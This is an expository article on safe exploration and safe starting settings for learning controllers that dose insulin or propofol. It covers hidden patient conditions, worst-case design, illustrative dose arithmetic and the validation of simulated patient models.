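# Safe exploration and initial policies for learning controllers in clinical dosing

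## Dosing a patient whose condition is partly hidden

Some drugs require a new dosing decision every few minutes. People with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make almost no insulin, need insulin day and night, in amounts that vary with food, sleep and activity. Patients under general anaesthesia need enough of a hypnotic drug to stay unconscious, but little more. In both cases, a computer program can take measurements from the patient, calculate a dose and control the pump. A *learning controller* is such a program that also adjusts its own settings as it gathers data. These settings are numbers such as a background insulin rate, a dose limit, or a gain, which sets how strongly the dose responds to a given error. Together, they determine the controller's *policy*, the rule that turns measurements into doses.

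The right settings depend on the patient, and the controller can learn how a patient responds only by giving the drug and measuring the effect. *Safe exploration* means trying new settings to learn from them while keeping every trial within *safety constraints*, which are measurable limits such as blood glucose staying above 70 mg/dL.

### The dosing loop

In the insulin systems that Boughton and Hovorka (2021) describe in *New closed-loop insulin systems*, a sensor under the skin sends glucose readings to an algorithm on a smartphone or on the pump. The algorithm computes an amount of insulin, and the pump infuses it under the skin. The sensor then picks up the change in glucose, and the cycle repeats. *Closed-loop systems*, a review of the commercial devices, puts the interval between adjustments at 5 to 10 minutes.

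For propofol, the most common intravenous hypnotic, the measurement usually comes from electrodes that record the brain's electrical activity (the electroencephalogram, or EEG). A monitor condenses this recording into a number called the Bispectral Index (BIS), which is near 100 in a fully conscious patient and 0 when the brain has no electrical activity. Khodaei, Candelino and colleagues (2019), in *Physiological Closed-Loop Control (PCLC) Systems*, give 40 to 60 as the acceptable range for general anaesthesia. The controller raises the infusion rate when the index is above its target and lowers the rate when the index is below it.

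*A comparison of propofol-to-BIS post-operative intensive care sedation* points out that a clinician who picks a starting dose, watches the patient and adjusts the dose is also running a closed loop, but at irregular intervals.

### From dose to effect, and why an overdose is hard to undo

Two branches of pharmacology describe what happens between the pump and the reading. Pharmacokinetics studies how the body absorbs a drug, distributes it and gets rid of it, or "what the body does to the drug", in the lay phrase that Bewernitz and Derendorf (2012) use in *Electroencephalogram-based pharmacodynamic measures*. Pharmacodynamics studies "what the drug does to the body", and relates the drug's concentration to its effect.

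For propofol the standard pharmacokinetic model has three compartments. Drug enters a central one (blood and the organs with the richest supply), moves back and forth between it and two others that stand for muscle and for fat and bone, and leaves as the body breaks it down. A further small compartment, the effect site, accounts for the lag between concentration in the blood and action on the brain:

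$$\frac{dC_e}{dt} = k_{e0}\,(C_p - C_e)$$

Here $C_p$ is the concentration in the blood plasma and $C_e$ the concentration at the effect site. With the value of 0.456 per minute that Khodaei and colleagues quote for $k_{e0}$, and a steady blood level, the gap between the two halves about every minute and a half. The pharmacodynamic part is an S-shaped curve, the Hill equation:

$$E = E_0 - E_{max}\,\frac{C_e^{\gamma}}{C_e^{\gamma} + EC_{50}^{\gamma}}$$

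$E$ is the BIS reading, $E_0$ the reading before any drug, $E_{max}$ the largest drop the drug can produce, $EC_{50}$ the concentration that produces half that drop, and $\gamma$ the steepness of the curve.

Insulin under the skin acts far more slowly. In *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues (2026) write that rapid-acting insulin starts to act after roughly 10 to 15 minutes and peaks at one to two hours. The sensor adds further delay because it measures glucose in the fluid between cells, which trails glucose in the blood.

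Suppose glucose climbs after a meal and the controller gives extra insulin. Twenty minutes later the reading is still high because most of that insulin has yet to act, so a controller that responds only to the reading gives more. An hour later, the doses act together and glucose falls too far. Clinicians call this insulin stacking. The usual defence is to track *insulin on board*, the part of earlier doses that has yet to act. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a simple version in which a dose loses a quarter of its original size each hour for four hours. One unit given an hour ago and two units given three hours ago would then leave 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25 units active.

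If the controller detects an insulin overdose late, it can stop the pump but cannot remove the insulin already delivered. A pump that carries only insulin cannot raise glucose either, so the patient has to eat sugar. Khodaei and colleagues note that even systems that shut off early, on a forecast of low glucose, protect less well when a lot of insulin is already in the tissue or the blood. Propofol has the same limitation. An infusion rate cannot go below zero, so the anaesthetist can only support the patient and wait for the drug to clear. *A Hybrid Automata Approach for Monitoring the Patient in the Loop* attributes the conservative dosing of most automated insulin systems to the problem of delay.

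Giving too little of a drug can also be dangerous. Too little propofol can leave a patient conscious during surgery, while too much can stop the patient's breathing and cause cardiovascular collapse, as *A Review of Modern Control Strategies for Clinical Evaluation of Propofol Anesthesia* sets out. Consciousness during surgery is rare. Most of the surveys since 1990 that Khodaei and colleagues tabulate found it in 0.07 to 0.2 percent of patients, although one survey of 1,238 patients in 2004 found 0.9 percent. With insulin, the harms of too much and too little can develop at different speeds. Low glucose can become an emergency within the hour. High glucose damages eyes, nerves and kidneys over years, and a severe lack of insulin leads to ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon,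 Lamp and Feng, 2026) accordingly penalises low glucose more heavily than high in its diabetes simulator. A dose of zero is therefore not a safe starting point. The controller has to aim for a concentration between the lowest that works and the lowest that is toxic, and this range differs from patient to patient.

### What the measurements leave out

A *hidden condition* is a fact about the patient or the situation that changes the response to a dose but that no sensor measures directly. Some hidden conditions are lasting differences between people. Age, weight and height partly predict how fast a patient clears propofol, but $EC_{50}$, the patient's sensitivity, has to be estimated from the measured response. Khodaei and colleagues reproduce a set of 12 patients that engineers often use to design and simulate anaesthesia controllers, in which $EC_{50}$ ranges from 4.82 to 13.70.

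The Hill equation predicts very different responses to the same dose across these patients. At an effect-site concentration of 5, on the same scale as those figures, one woman in the set, aged 34, has a predicted BIS of about 50, the middle of the surgical range. Another, aged 28, has a predicted BIS of about 83, far too high for an incision. A third patient, despite her high $EC_{50}$ of 13.70, has a predicted BIS of 59 because her $E_{max}$ is also very large. Sensitivity depends on several parameters at once, so a controller that estimates only one of them can still get the dose wrong.

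Other conditions change within a single patient, sometimes within minutes. Light aerobic exercise can lower glucose, while short bursts of intense effort can raise it for a long time afterwards. Exercise can also speed the absorption of insulin already under the skin, so glucose drops without a new dose. Poor sleep lowers insulin sensitivity, and Khodaei and colleagues cite work in healthy adults in which the timing of sleep and meals shifted insulin sensitivity and the function of insulin-producing cells by 15 to 20 percent. Illness and stress also alter insulin needs. During surgery, inserting a breathing tube into the windpipe or making the first cut can rouse the patient and raise the BIS with no change in the amount of drug. When the surgeon pauses, the same infusion becomes more than the patient needs.

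Measurements also contain errors. Glucose sensors are less accurate on their first day of use and at low glucose levels, where accuracy matters most. Blinks, scalp muscle tension and mains electricity contaminate the EEG. This noise tends to average out over repeated readings, but some errors do not. In one study that Khodaei and colleagues describe, fully awake volunteers who received only muscle-paralysing drugs scored below 50 on the BIS. A controller relying on that score would have treated them as anaesthetised.

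These sources of ignorance can all produce the same reading. Say the BIS drops to 35 when the target is 50. The patient may be unusually sensitive to propofol, the surgeon may have paused, or a paralysing drug may have lowered the index while the brain stayed as it was. More data will gradually show how sensitive the patient is, provided that sensitivity stays constant. If the condition changes, old data become misleading and the controller has to discount them. Detecting a bias in the monitor requires a second source, such as heart rate, blood pressure or an anaesthetist who knows which drugs the patient has had, because further readings from the same monitor share the bias. A controller's *patient-state estimate*, its current inference about the hidden condition, is therefore of little use without a statement of its uncertainty.

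### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program learns from the consequences of its own actions. Ribba (2023), in *Reinforcement learning as an innovative model-based approach*, explains it with simulated propofol dosing. The *state* describes the patient at a given moment, for instance by the BIS. The *action* is to give a dose or withhold it, and the *reward* is higher the closer the BIS then comes to its target. A common version, Q-learning, estimates the total reward that will follow each action in each state and updates that estimate after every step. The aim is to find a rule that does well over the whole course of treatment, including the delayed effects of early doses. The search space is large because one yes-or-no decision every 5 seconds allows more than 16 million different sequences in two minutes of dosing.

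Bayesian optimisation usually works at a coarser level, trying out whole settings one after another. Each trial is demanding, so the program can run only a few. A trial might be one night on a particular background insulin rate. The method starts with a statistical model that predicts how good each setting is likely to be and how uncertain that prediction is. It picks the next setting because the predicted result is good or because the prediction is very uncertain, runs the trial, and updates the model with the outcome. Thompson sampling, one of several ways to pick the next setting, draws one plausible version of the model at random and acts as if it were true. Ribba mentions it in connection with a phone app that prompts people to walk. As the data accumulate, the plausible versions become more alike and the program experiments less.

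Both methods learn by sometimes doing something other than what currently looks best, and in their ordinary form neither rules out experiments that are too dangerous to run. In *Active Query Selection*, the learner trained for 2,000 episodes on a simulated patient, choosing at each step among six insulin doses that ranged from zero to 320 times the patient's background dose. It chose partly at random, favouring doses that had done well before. A simulation can restart after a disastrous episode, but nobody can take back a dose given to a real patient. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, call the risks of such exploration unjustifiable outside a formal trial.

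Adding a penalty for harm does not guarantee safety. The standard formulation of safe reinforcement learning, which Kwon and colleagues summarise, maximises the average reward while keeping the average total of a measure of harm, such as time spent at low glucose, under a fixed limit. A policy can meet this limit across a population and still harm the few patients who respond most strongly. The program may also need to cause some harm during training before it learns to avoid it.

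### Records, simulators and patients

Most researchers therefore avoid having the program learn by experimenting on patients. In *offline* learning, it learns only from records of past treatment and tries no doses itself. *GUIDE* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for people with type 1 diabetes, credits earlier work by Emerson and colleagues with learning effective insulin policies this way, without the risks of exploration. However, the records show only what happened after the doses clinicians gave, so the program has to extrapolate for any other dose. Checking a new policy against the same records can also make it look better than it is.

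Frost and colleagues measured one way this goes wrong. Researchers often sort hospital records into regular blocks of a few hours before training. In intensive-care records, this reversed the apparent order of over 70 percent of the glucose readings and insulin changes that fell in the same block, so that a high reading seemed to follow the insulin increase it had prompted. The researchers then trained three learning algorithms on data from 30 virtual patients. With four-hour blocks, all three did worse than the policy that had generated the data, yet evaluation on the blocked records predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the algorithms achieved in the simulator. The predictions were reasonably accurate when the researchers kept the original timings, so the error came more from the processing than from offline learning itself. Few groups would have caught it, because of the 50 healthcare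 studies of offline reinforcement learning that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 45 tested their policies only on historical data, two used a simulated environment and three ran a prospective trial in people.

A controller that learns in a *simulator* can run unlimited experiments. The US Food and Drug Administration has approved the best-known diabetes simulator, UVA/Padova, as a substitute for animal testing before human trials of insulin controllers. But it does not represent every patient. Kwon and colleagues trained policies with eight safe-learning algorithms on one group of simulated patients, then tested them on new simulated patients whose metabolic traits the policies could not observe. Policies that had met their safety limits in training frequently broke them on the new patients, across types of diabetes and age groups. Both groups came from the same simulator, and a real person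 may differ from everyone in them.

Of these routes, only learning *on the patient* involves exploring on a person, and only it can uncover the hidden condition of the individual on the pump. (Computer scientists call any learning by direct interaction "online", including interaction with a simulator, so you cannot tell from the word alone whether anyone was at risk.) Good initial settings derived from records or simulation will shorten the search, but the controller gives the first dose before it has observed any response from this patient. The setting for that dose must be tolerable for both a very sensitive patient and a very resistant one, because the controller cannot yet distinguish between them.

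## A starting setting that is safe in every hidden condition

Robots raise the same difficulty as patients, because the machine has to move before anyone can tell how it will respond. *Safe reinforcement learning in uncertain contexts* (Baumann and Schön, 2024) turns this difficulty into a formal assumption. The test machine is a Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to the end of a rotating arm, and the controller has to keep the pole upright. The tip of the pole may carry one of two weights or none, which changes how the pole moves. The controller cannot directly measure the weight, so the weight is a hidden condition, like a patient's insulin sensitivity.

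### The requirement

Write $a$ for a setting, $c$ for the hidden condition and $\mathcal{C}$ for the set of conditions that the designer considers. Each safety constraint becomes a function $g_i(a,c)$, which is positive when the limit holds with room to spare, zero exactly at the limit and negative beyond it. For a glucose floor of 70 mg/dL, $g$ could be the lowest glucose reading minus 70. The designer does not know these functions in advance, and the controller observes their values, with some noise, only by running an experiment. Baumann and Schön's Assumption 3 is that the designer nevertheless knows at least one setting $a$ for which

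$$g_i(a,c) > 0 \quad \text{for all } c \in \mathcal{C} \text{ and all } i, \text{ with probability at least } 1-\delta_{\text{safe}}.$$

A setting that meets this requirement is a *universally safe setting*. Baumann and Schön concede that the assumption may seem strong, but they argue that the controller needs some policy to start with and cannot yet estimate the condition during the first experiment. The requirement also matters after the first run, because their algorithm returns to the universally safe setting whenever it has to identify the condition again.

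The probability of harm must be at most $\delta_{\text{safe}}$ within each hidden condition separately. This small probability allows for noise and for imperfect knowledge of $g$; it is not the share of patients whom the setting may harm. Suppose 3 percent of patients are extremely sensitive and a certain starting dose harms all of them and nobody else. The dose is safe for 97 percent of the population, but the probability of safety for a sensitive patient is zero, so the dose fails the requirement for every $\delta_{\text{safe}}$ below 1.

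The requirement also covers only the conditions in $\mathcal{C}$. Baumann and Schön say that their method can handle unlisted conditions by adding a new category when the data match none of the old ones. The new category solves the classification problem, but it does not make the starting setting safe in the new condition. If the designer considered only patients whose glucose falls by up to 60 mg/dL per unit of insulin, the guarantee does not cover a patient whose glucose falls by 70.

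*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) sets a similar requirement without listing conditions. The starting policy must keep within its safety limit under every model of the system that is still plausible before the first trial. The difficulty of finding a safe start therefore depends on how many models the designer has already ruled out. The limit applies to the expected total of a measure of harm, as is standard in safe reinforcement learning, so it is weaker than a floor that must hold at each reading.

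### One setting for all, or one for each

The requirement is easier to meet when the controller can observe the condition. In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) tune the controller of a small four-rotor drone. The controller observes conditions such as the battery level, weather or flying speed before it picks a setting. They therefore assume only that each condition that occurs has at least one known safe setting, not that a single setting is safe in every condition.

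With $\forall$ for "for every" and $\exists$ for "there is", and leaving out the probabilities, the two assumptions are:

$$\text{one for each:} \quad \forall c \;\, \exists a \;\, \forall i: \; g_i(a,c) \geq 0$$

$$\text{one for all:} \quad \exists a \;\, \forall c \;\, \forall i: \; g_i(a,c) \geq 0$$

In the upper line the choice of $a$ comes after $c$ and may depend on it. In the lower line it comes before, and the same $a$ has to serve whatever $c$ turns out to be. A setting that is safe for all conditions is obviously safe for each, so the lower line implies the upper one. The reverse does not hold. Every patient may have a safe dose even though no dose is safe for every patient. (Baumann and Schön also use a strict inequality for the starting setting, which keeps it off the limit itself.)

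Control theorists have studied this gap for decades under the name of simultaneous stabilisation. To stabilise a system is to keep it from running away after a disturbance. Guan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Solution to the Generalized Champagne Problem on Simultaneous Stabilization of Linear Systems* that a single linear system always has a stabilising controller unless it contains a particular kind of internal cancellation. But several systems may have no stabilising controller in common. The "Champagne Problem", for example, is whether one controller can stabilise three specified systems, each of which is easy to stabilise alone. Patel showed in 1999 that none can.

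Guan and colleagues then solved a more general version, in which the three systems depend on one adjustable number. They proved that a common controller exists only if this number is zero or its size exceeds 1/16. In the original problem the number is 1/17, so a slight change in the systems would have reversed the answer.

There is also no simple test for the general case. Guan and colleagues cite Blondel and Gevers's result that, for three arbitrary linear systems, no finite combination of arithmetic, logic and sign checks on the systems' coefficients can decide whether a common controller exists. *Exact Decision and a Surjective Stabilizer Atlas for Affine Coprime-Factor Segments* (2026) still accepts that limit and gets exact answers only by restricting the family of systems.

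If more drug always pushes the measurement the same way, and patients differ only in how strongly they respond, the designer needs to check a starting setting on only the most and least sensitive patients. This shortcut becomes unreliable when patients differ in several ways, as the simulated propofol patients do, because the most sensitive patient at a low dose may not be the most sensitive at a high one.

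### Three patients and one dose

The following example is invented and is not medical advice. A patient's glucose is 250 mg/dL. After a dose of $d$ units of insulin it settles at

$$G = 250 - s\,d$$

where $s$ is the patient's sensitivity, the fall in glucose per unit. The patient has a sensitivity of 20, 40 or 60, and the controller does not know which. Glucose must stay at or above 70, so it may fall by at most 180.

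If the controller knew the sensitivity, it could give up to 180/20 = 9 units to the least sensitive patient, 4.5 to the middle one and 3 to the most sensitive. Since it doesn't, its limit is 3 units for every patient, because 9 units would be correct for the least sensitive patient but lethal for the most sensitive. At 3 units, the most sensitive patient ends exactly at 70 and the middle one at 130. The least sensitive ends at 190, still well above normal, though that patient could have taken three times as much insulin.

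So far the only constraint is a floor on glucose, which can't rule out every dose because a dose of zero always satisfies it. Too little insulin also does harm, so we now add a ceiling. The table gives the smallest dose that brings each patient's glucose down to a ceiling of 200 or 180.

| Sensitivity (mg/dL per unit) | Largest dose for 70 or above | Glucose after 3 units | Smallest dose for 200 or below | Smallest dose for 180 or below |
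|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 | 190 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 40 | 4.5 | 130 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 60 | 3 | 70 | 0.83 | 1.17 |

With the ceiling at 200, the least sensitive patient needs at least 2.5 units and the most sensitive can take at most 3, so any dose from 2.5 to 3 is universally safe. With the ceiling at 180, the least sensitive patient needs at least 3.5 units, which would take the most sensitive one down to 40. No dose is then universally safe, although each patient taken alone still has a wide range of safe doses.

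The same calculation works for any ceiling $U$ and any spread of sensitivities. The dose has to satisfy

$$\frac{250-U}{s_{\min}} \;\leq\; d \;\leq\; \frac{180}{s_{\max}}$$

and such a dose exists only if $s_{\max}/s_{\min} \leq 180/(250-U)$. In words, the ratio between the most and the least sensitive patient must not exceed the ratio between the largest fall the constraints permit and the smallest fall they demand. Here the patients differ by a factor of 3. A ceiling of 200 tolerates a factor of 3.6, a ceiling of 180 only about 2.6, and the changeover comes at 190.

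Noise narrows the range of safe doses from both ends and may leave it empty at the probability a clinician would insist on. With a ceiling of 200 mg/dL, no dose leaves a margin of more than 7.5 mg/dL at both the floor and the ceiling. Suppose the final glucose varies randomly around the formula's prediction with a standard deviation of 10 mg/dL. Keeping each limit with 95 percent probability in the patient nearest to it then requires a margin of about 16 mg/dL, which no dose offers. The best compromise, 2.875 units, achieves about 77 percent.

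Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, derive a first dose range by similar reasoning, for a toxicity limit without a lower bound on benefit. In their model both toxicity and its random variation grow with the dose. Before any data arrive, they allow a dose whose effect $g(\alpha)$, on a scale from 0 for no drug to 1 for the full dose, satisfies

$$g(\alpha) \;\leq\; \frac{\tau}{\kappa_2\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)} + \kappa_3\kappa_4}$$

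Here $g$ is a dose-response curve, not a constraint function as above. The numerator $\tau$ is the toxicity limit. The product $\kappa_3\kappa_4$ is the greatest average toxicity at full dose that any patient could have under the paper's assumptions, and the other term is an allowance for random variation. Like 180/60, the formula divides a permitted harm by the worst possible sensitivity. Tightening $\delta$ from 1 in 20 to 1 in 1,000 raises the allowance for random variation by only about half. The bounds on the worst patient usually lower the starting dose more, and somebody has to supply them.

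### When no dose suits everyone

If the safe range is empty, the designer knows before the first dose not to start with the policy as it stands. The designer can then remove some of the hidden conditions, most directly by measuring something first. In the example with the ceiling at 180, the conflict is entirely between the two extreme patients, so the measurement only has to exclude one of them. If a previous treatment record or a laboratory test rules out a sensitivity of 60, the safe range becomes 3.5 to 4.5 units, and if it rules out 20, the range becomes 1.75 to 3 units.

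In Wendl and colleagues' terms, prior data shrink the set of plausible models. A simulator can also shrink this set if the designer knows how far it can be from reality. Any measurement error then adds to the risk. If the test wrongly clears some patients whose sensitivity is 60, even the smallest dose in the new range lowers their glucose to 40 mg/dL, so the designer has to count the test's error rate towards $\delta_{\text{safe}}$.

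Excluding patients is the usual approach in trials, and it has the same effect on the arithmetic. Because the condition is hidden, the designer has to exclude patients by something visible, such as age, kidney function or a history of severe low glucose, and hope that it tracks sensitivity closely enough. Such a rule will exclude some patients whom the controller could have treated safely. It may also admit some whom it could not, and the guarantee does not cover them.

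The remaining choice is to hand over to a clinician. Berkenkamp and colleagues build this into their assumption by letting the controller stop and defer to an expert when a condition arises for which it has no known safe setting. Their controller can detect such a condition. A dosing controller that cannot detect the patient's condition has to hand over before the first dose whenever no single dose is safe in all the conditions the patient might have. The clinician does not know the patient's sensitivity either, but has options that a program controlling one pump lacks, such as using a different drug, observing the patient more closely, or keeping sugar at the bedside in case glucose falls.

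A designer could also raise the ceiling from 180 to 190, which would make a dose of exactly 3 units acceptable. Raising it is sometimes reasonable, since the limit is partly a judgement about how long a patient can tolerate high glucose. But this is a clinical decision about acceptable harm, and a programmer should not make it just to get the software to run.

### When adapting does not help either

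The example so far has allowed only a single dose, but a policy can give 1 unit, wait, and then give more based on the result. The patient's glucose settles at 230, 210 or 190, which (ignoring noise) reveals the sensitivity, and the policy can bring the total to 4, 3 or 2 units. The final readings are 170, 130 and 130, all between the floor of 70 and the ceiling of 180. So a policy can still succeed when the range of acceptable single doses is empty.

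This works only if the ceiling applies at the end. All three patients are above 180 during the wait, which is long because insulin acts slowly. If glucose has to be below 180 by the first check, the first dose must achieve that by itself, and no single dose works for all three patients.

Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, define infeasibility in this stronger sense. They study one of the simplest problems in control, which is to keep a quantity near zero with as little effort as possible. Room temperature, measured from its target, is one of their examples. The quantity $x$ changes at each step according to

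$$x_{t+1} = \alpha x_t + \beta u_t + w_t$$

where $u_t$ is the control, $w_t$ is random noise, and the controller does not know $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The expected next position, $\alpha x_t + \beta u_t$, has to stay within fixed limits at every step.

Schiffer and Janson point out that with no prior knowledge of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, no first action is guaranteed to be safe. Whenever $x$ is not zero, any action the controller takes would let $x$ go out of bounds for some pair of values. They therefore assume a known range for each. The problem is infeasible if no controller, even one that uses everything it has observed so far, stays within the limits with high probability for every pair in those ranges. An infeasible problem needs more information or looser limits, because no learning algorithm can solve it as posed.

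They also give a condition that is sufficient for a safe start. The controller picks any pair $(\alpha', \beta')$ from the known ranges and applies $u = -(\alpha'/\beta')\,x$, which would cancel the movement exactly if the guess were right. A wrong guess leaves an error proportional to the width of the ranges. With limits of $\pm D$, noise no larger than $\bar{w}$, $\alpha$ at most $\bar\alpha$ and $\beta$ at least $\underline{\beta}$ (which is above zero), the error stays within the limits if

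$$\text{width} \;\leq\; \frac{D}{(1+\bar{\alpha}/\underline{\beta})\,(D+\bar{w})}$$

apart from a small term that vanishes over long runs. Take $D = \bar{w} = 1$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both lie between 0.9 and 1.1, the width is 0.2 and the bound is 0.225, so the start is safe. If both lie between 0.8 and 1.2, the width is 0.4 and the bound falls to 0.2. The second case may still be feasible with some other controller, because the condition is sufficient and not necessary. Schiffer and Janson say they know of no work that has pinned down exactly how much prior information a safe start needs.

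Their bound does not apply to drug dosing. It assumes that the controller can both raise and lower the variable it controls, and that each action takes effect at the next step. An insulin pump can only lower glucose, and the effect takes an hour or more to appear, both of which make dosing harder. Their definition of infeasibility still applies. With it, the designer can ask whether any sequence of doses and measurements could suit everyone, which is a better question than whether one dose does.

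In this analysis, the starting policy needs to be safe only for a warm-up period, which for a run of $T$ steps lasts $\sqrt{T}$ or $T^{2/3}$ steps, depending on the version of the result. For 10,000 steps, that is 100 or about 460. During this period, the policy has to stay safe while the controller adds small random variations to its actions to learn from them. A starting dose exactly at the limit would not qualify, because any upward variation would exceed it.

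### How little the first policy may do

Baumann and Schön note that the initial setting "can have arbitrarily bad performance", which makes their assumption easier to meet. Their example is a mobile robot that has to reach a target without hitting obstacles, on surfaces it does not know. A policy that barely moves the robot earns almost no reward, but it can serve as the initial setting because it is safe on every surface.

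The remark is true of the robot, which hits nothing if it stands still, but not of the paper's own pendulum experiment. Failure there means dropping the pole, and a controller that barely acts would drop it within moments. The initial setting therefore had to balance the pole with either weight or with none, which is already most of the control task.

The mathematics separates the reward, which may be arbitrarily low, from the constraints, which must hold, so whether doing nothing counts as safe depends entirely on which harms the designer has written as constraints. The algorithm in *Safe Bayesian Optimization using Interior-Point Methods* (Krishnamoorthy and Doyle, 2022) searches for the best insulin dose to take with a meal. It assumes a known safe starting point, and the paper gives a dose of zero as an example. Zero is safe in this formulation because the only constraint is that glucose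 stays above 70 after the meal. The paper also describes the harm of prolonged glucose above 180, but includes it in the objective, so a dose that leaves glucose too high lowers the score without violating a constraint.

Starting at or near a zero dose is defensible for a single meal. A patient who misses one mealtime dose while the background insulin keeps running will have high glucose for some hours, and the next dose can correct it. Setting a pump's background rate the same way would risk ketoacidosis. The harm would come even sooner under anaesthesia, where an infusion of nearly zero satisfies every limit on overdose but leaves the patient awake for the first incision.

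The constraints $g_i$ for a drug controller must therefore limit underdosing as well as overdosing, which makes the remark much less reassuring. With a ceiling of 200 in the invented example, the first dose cannot be arbitrarily poor, because it has to lower the least sensitive patient's glucose by at least 50 mg/dL. It may still be only adequate rather than good. A ceiling that applies only after four hours permits a much more cautious start than one that applies at once, so the designer should state the period over which each constraint holds.

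Starting with a very small dose has another drawback, even where it harms nobody, because it reveals little about the patient. In the model that Dragazis and Pacchiano use, a dose of zero is always safe, but rounds with a zero dose give no information and their algorithm discards them. In the example, a dose of 0.1 units would lower glucose by 2, 4 or 6 mg/dL, depending on the patient. With random variation of 10 mg/dL, telling a sensitivity of 20 mg/dL per unit from one of 40 at 95 percent confidence would take about 270 repetitions. It would take three repetitions at 1 unit and a single dose at 3 units.

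## How a cautious starting setting is justified

A designer who claims that a starting setting is safe in every hidden condition has to support the claim before the controller treats anyone. The support can be a calculation, a test on simulated patients, a statistical assumption about how patients vary, or the record of what clinicians already do. Combining them makes sense because each has a different weakness.

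### Worst-case design

The three-patient insulin example was a small worst-case design in which only the patient's sensitivity was uncertain. With a realistic model, the designer bounds each of many uncertain parameters, searches for the combination that comes closest to breaking a constraint, and changes the setting until that combination is safe too. Some propofol controllers use this kind of robust design. The method proves that the setting is safe for every patient within the bounds, including very rare ones, without assuming how common each kind of patient is.

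Finding the worst-case patient can be difficult. Ten uncertain parameters have 1,024 combinations of highest and lowest values, and the worst case may not be at any of them. Some combinations may also describe no real patient. For example, if people who absorb insulin quickly also clear it quickly, nobody has both the fastest absorption and the slowest clearance. The starting dose must still suit a virtual patient with both traits unless the designer has data on how they vary together that rule out the combination.

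The bounds also need evidence. FDA's 2023 guidance *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* covers devices that measure the body and adjust treatment automatically. It advises manufacturers to consider worst-case as well as normal clinical conditions when they set the range of patient variability, and gives the clinical literature as a possible source. But a published range covers only the people studied. If a study measured insulin sensitivity in 40 people, the chance that the next person from the same population falls outside the observed range is 2/(40+1), or about 5 percent. A designer who uses the observed range as the bound therefore leaves out about one patient in 20, half of them on the dangerous, highly sensitive side.

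Wider bounds help with this problem, but they lead to a weaker starting dose or none at all. They do not account for effects missing from the equations, so if the model has no term for exercise, the proof does not cover patients who exercise.

### Testing on virtual patients

A designer can usually use more detailed equations in a simulation than in a proof. The UVA/Padova diabetes simulator, developed at the universities of Virginia and Padua, uses differential equations to model the movement of glucose from the gut into the blood and of insulin from under the skin to the tissues where it acts. Each virtual patient is a set of values for parameters such as the rate of absorption and the sensitivity to insulin. The full version has 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. A developer connects the controller to a simulated sensor and pump, schedules meals, and counts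 how often each patient's glucose leaves the permitted range.

In 2008, the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials. A good result in the simulator can support an application to study a controller in people without first testing it in dogs or pigs, but it does not replace the human study. The developers based the original equations on meal experiments with about 200 people without diabetes, then changed the parameters to represent type 1 diabetes.

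Suppose that a controller completes its tests without a single failure. Let $p$ be the probability that a randomly chosen patient has a failure, for instance glucose below 70 mg/dL. If the $n$ patients are independent, the chance that none of them fails is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

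If a controller harms none of 100 test patients, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 2.95 percent. A controller that harms 2 percent of patients would still pass such a test about 13 percent of the time. Testing on the full set of 300 virtual patients lowers the bound only to about 1 percent. To claim a failure rate below 0.1 percent with the same confidence, the designer needs 2,995 patients and no failures, or about 4,740 patients if the controller fails on one.

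The sample size in these figures is the number of patients, not the number of runs. Simulating the same 100 patients for 30 nights each produces 3,000 nights without a failure, but still tests only 100 sensitivities. The formula also assumes that the designer did not tune the controller on the test patients. If the designer adjusts the settings after every failure and retests on the same patients, the controller will eventually pass, but the 3 percent bound will no longer apply.

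A universally safe setting has to be safe within each hidden condition, so a low failure rate across the population is also not enough. To bound the failure rate within a particular condition at 3 percent, the designer needs 100 patients who have that condition. If the condition affects 3 percent of people, a random sample would need about 3,300 patients to include 100 who have it. In a simulator, the designer can generate 100 such patients directly, but only if somebody has thought of the condition.

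It is easy to simulate 3,000 patients, but the resulting bound on the failure rate applies only to the simulated population. Suppose that 2 percent of real patients respond in a way that the simulator never produces, however many patients it simulates, and that the starting setting harms all of them. The real failure rate could then be about 2.1 percent, although the simulation supports a bound of 0.1 percent.

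### Whether to believe the patient model

Evidence about the model has to come from outside the simulation. *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models* (Parvinian, Pathmanathan and colleagues, 2019), a review written by FDA staff, covers the patient models that engineers use to develop controllers for blood pressure, ventilation and anaesthesia. It distinguishes verification, which checks that the software solves its equations correctly, from validation, which checks that they are the right equations. Validation compares the model's predictions with real measurements, which most modellers accept should be different from those used to build the model.

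Developers often offer a good fit to the original data instead. Parvinian and colleagues call this calibration and count it as part of building a model, not testing it. A fitted model can go wrong at doses outside the data, and the Hill equation for propofol shows how. When the concentration $C_e$ is far below $EC_{50}$, the predicted drop in BIS is approximately

$$E_{max}\left(\frac{C_e}{EC_{50}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

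so a patient with a large $E_{max}$ and a high $EC_{50}$ can respond to small doses exactly as a patient with a small $E_{max}$ and a low $EC_{50}$ does. The two respond differently to large doses. Low-dose data cannot separate them, and a modeller who picks one of the two parameter sets may be badly wrong about a surgical dose. Parvinian and colleagues use the term identifiability analysis for checking whether the data can pin the parameters down.

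Modellers also tend to borrow existing patient models. One widely used model predicts how blood pressure responds to nitroprusside, a drug that lowers it. Several groups changed its parameters to represent unusually sensitive patients or patients whose response shifts over time, and then tested their controllers on the result. Parvinian and colleagues found that these groups rarely gave evidence that the modified model still matched human physiology across the new range. The worst case in such a test may therefore be physiologically impossible, and the test may omit real patients for whom the controller is more dangerous.

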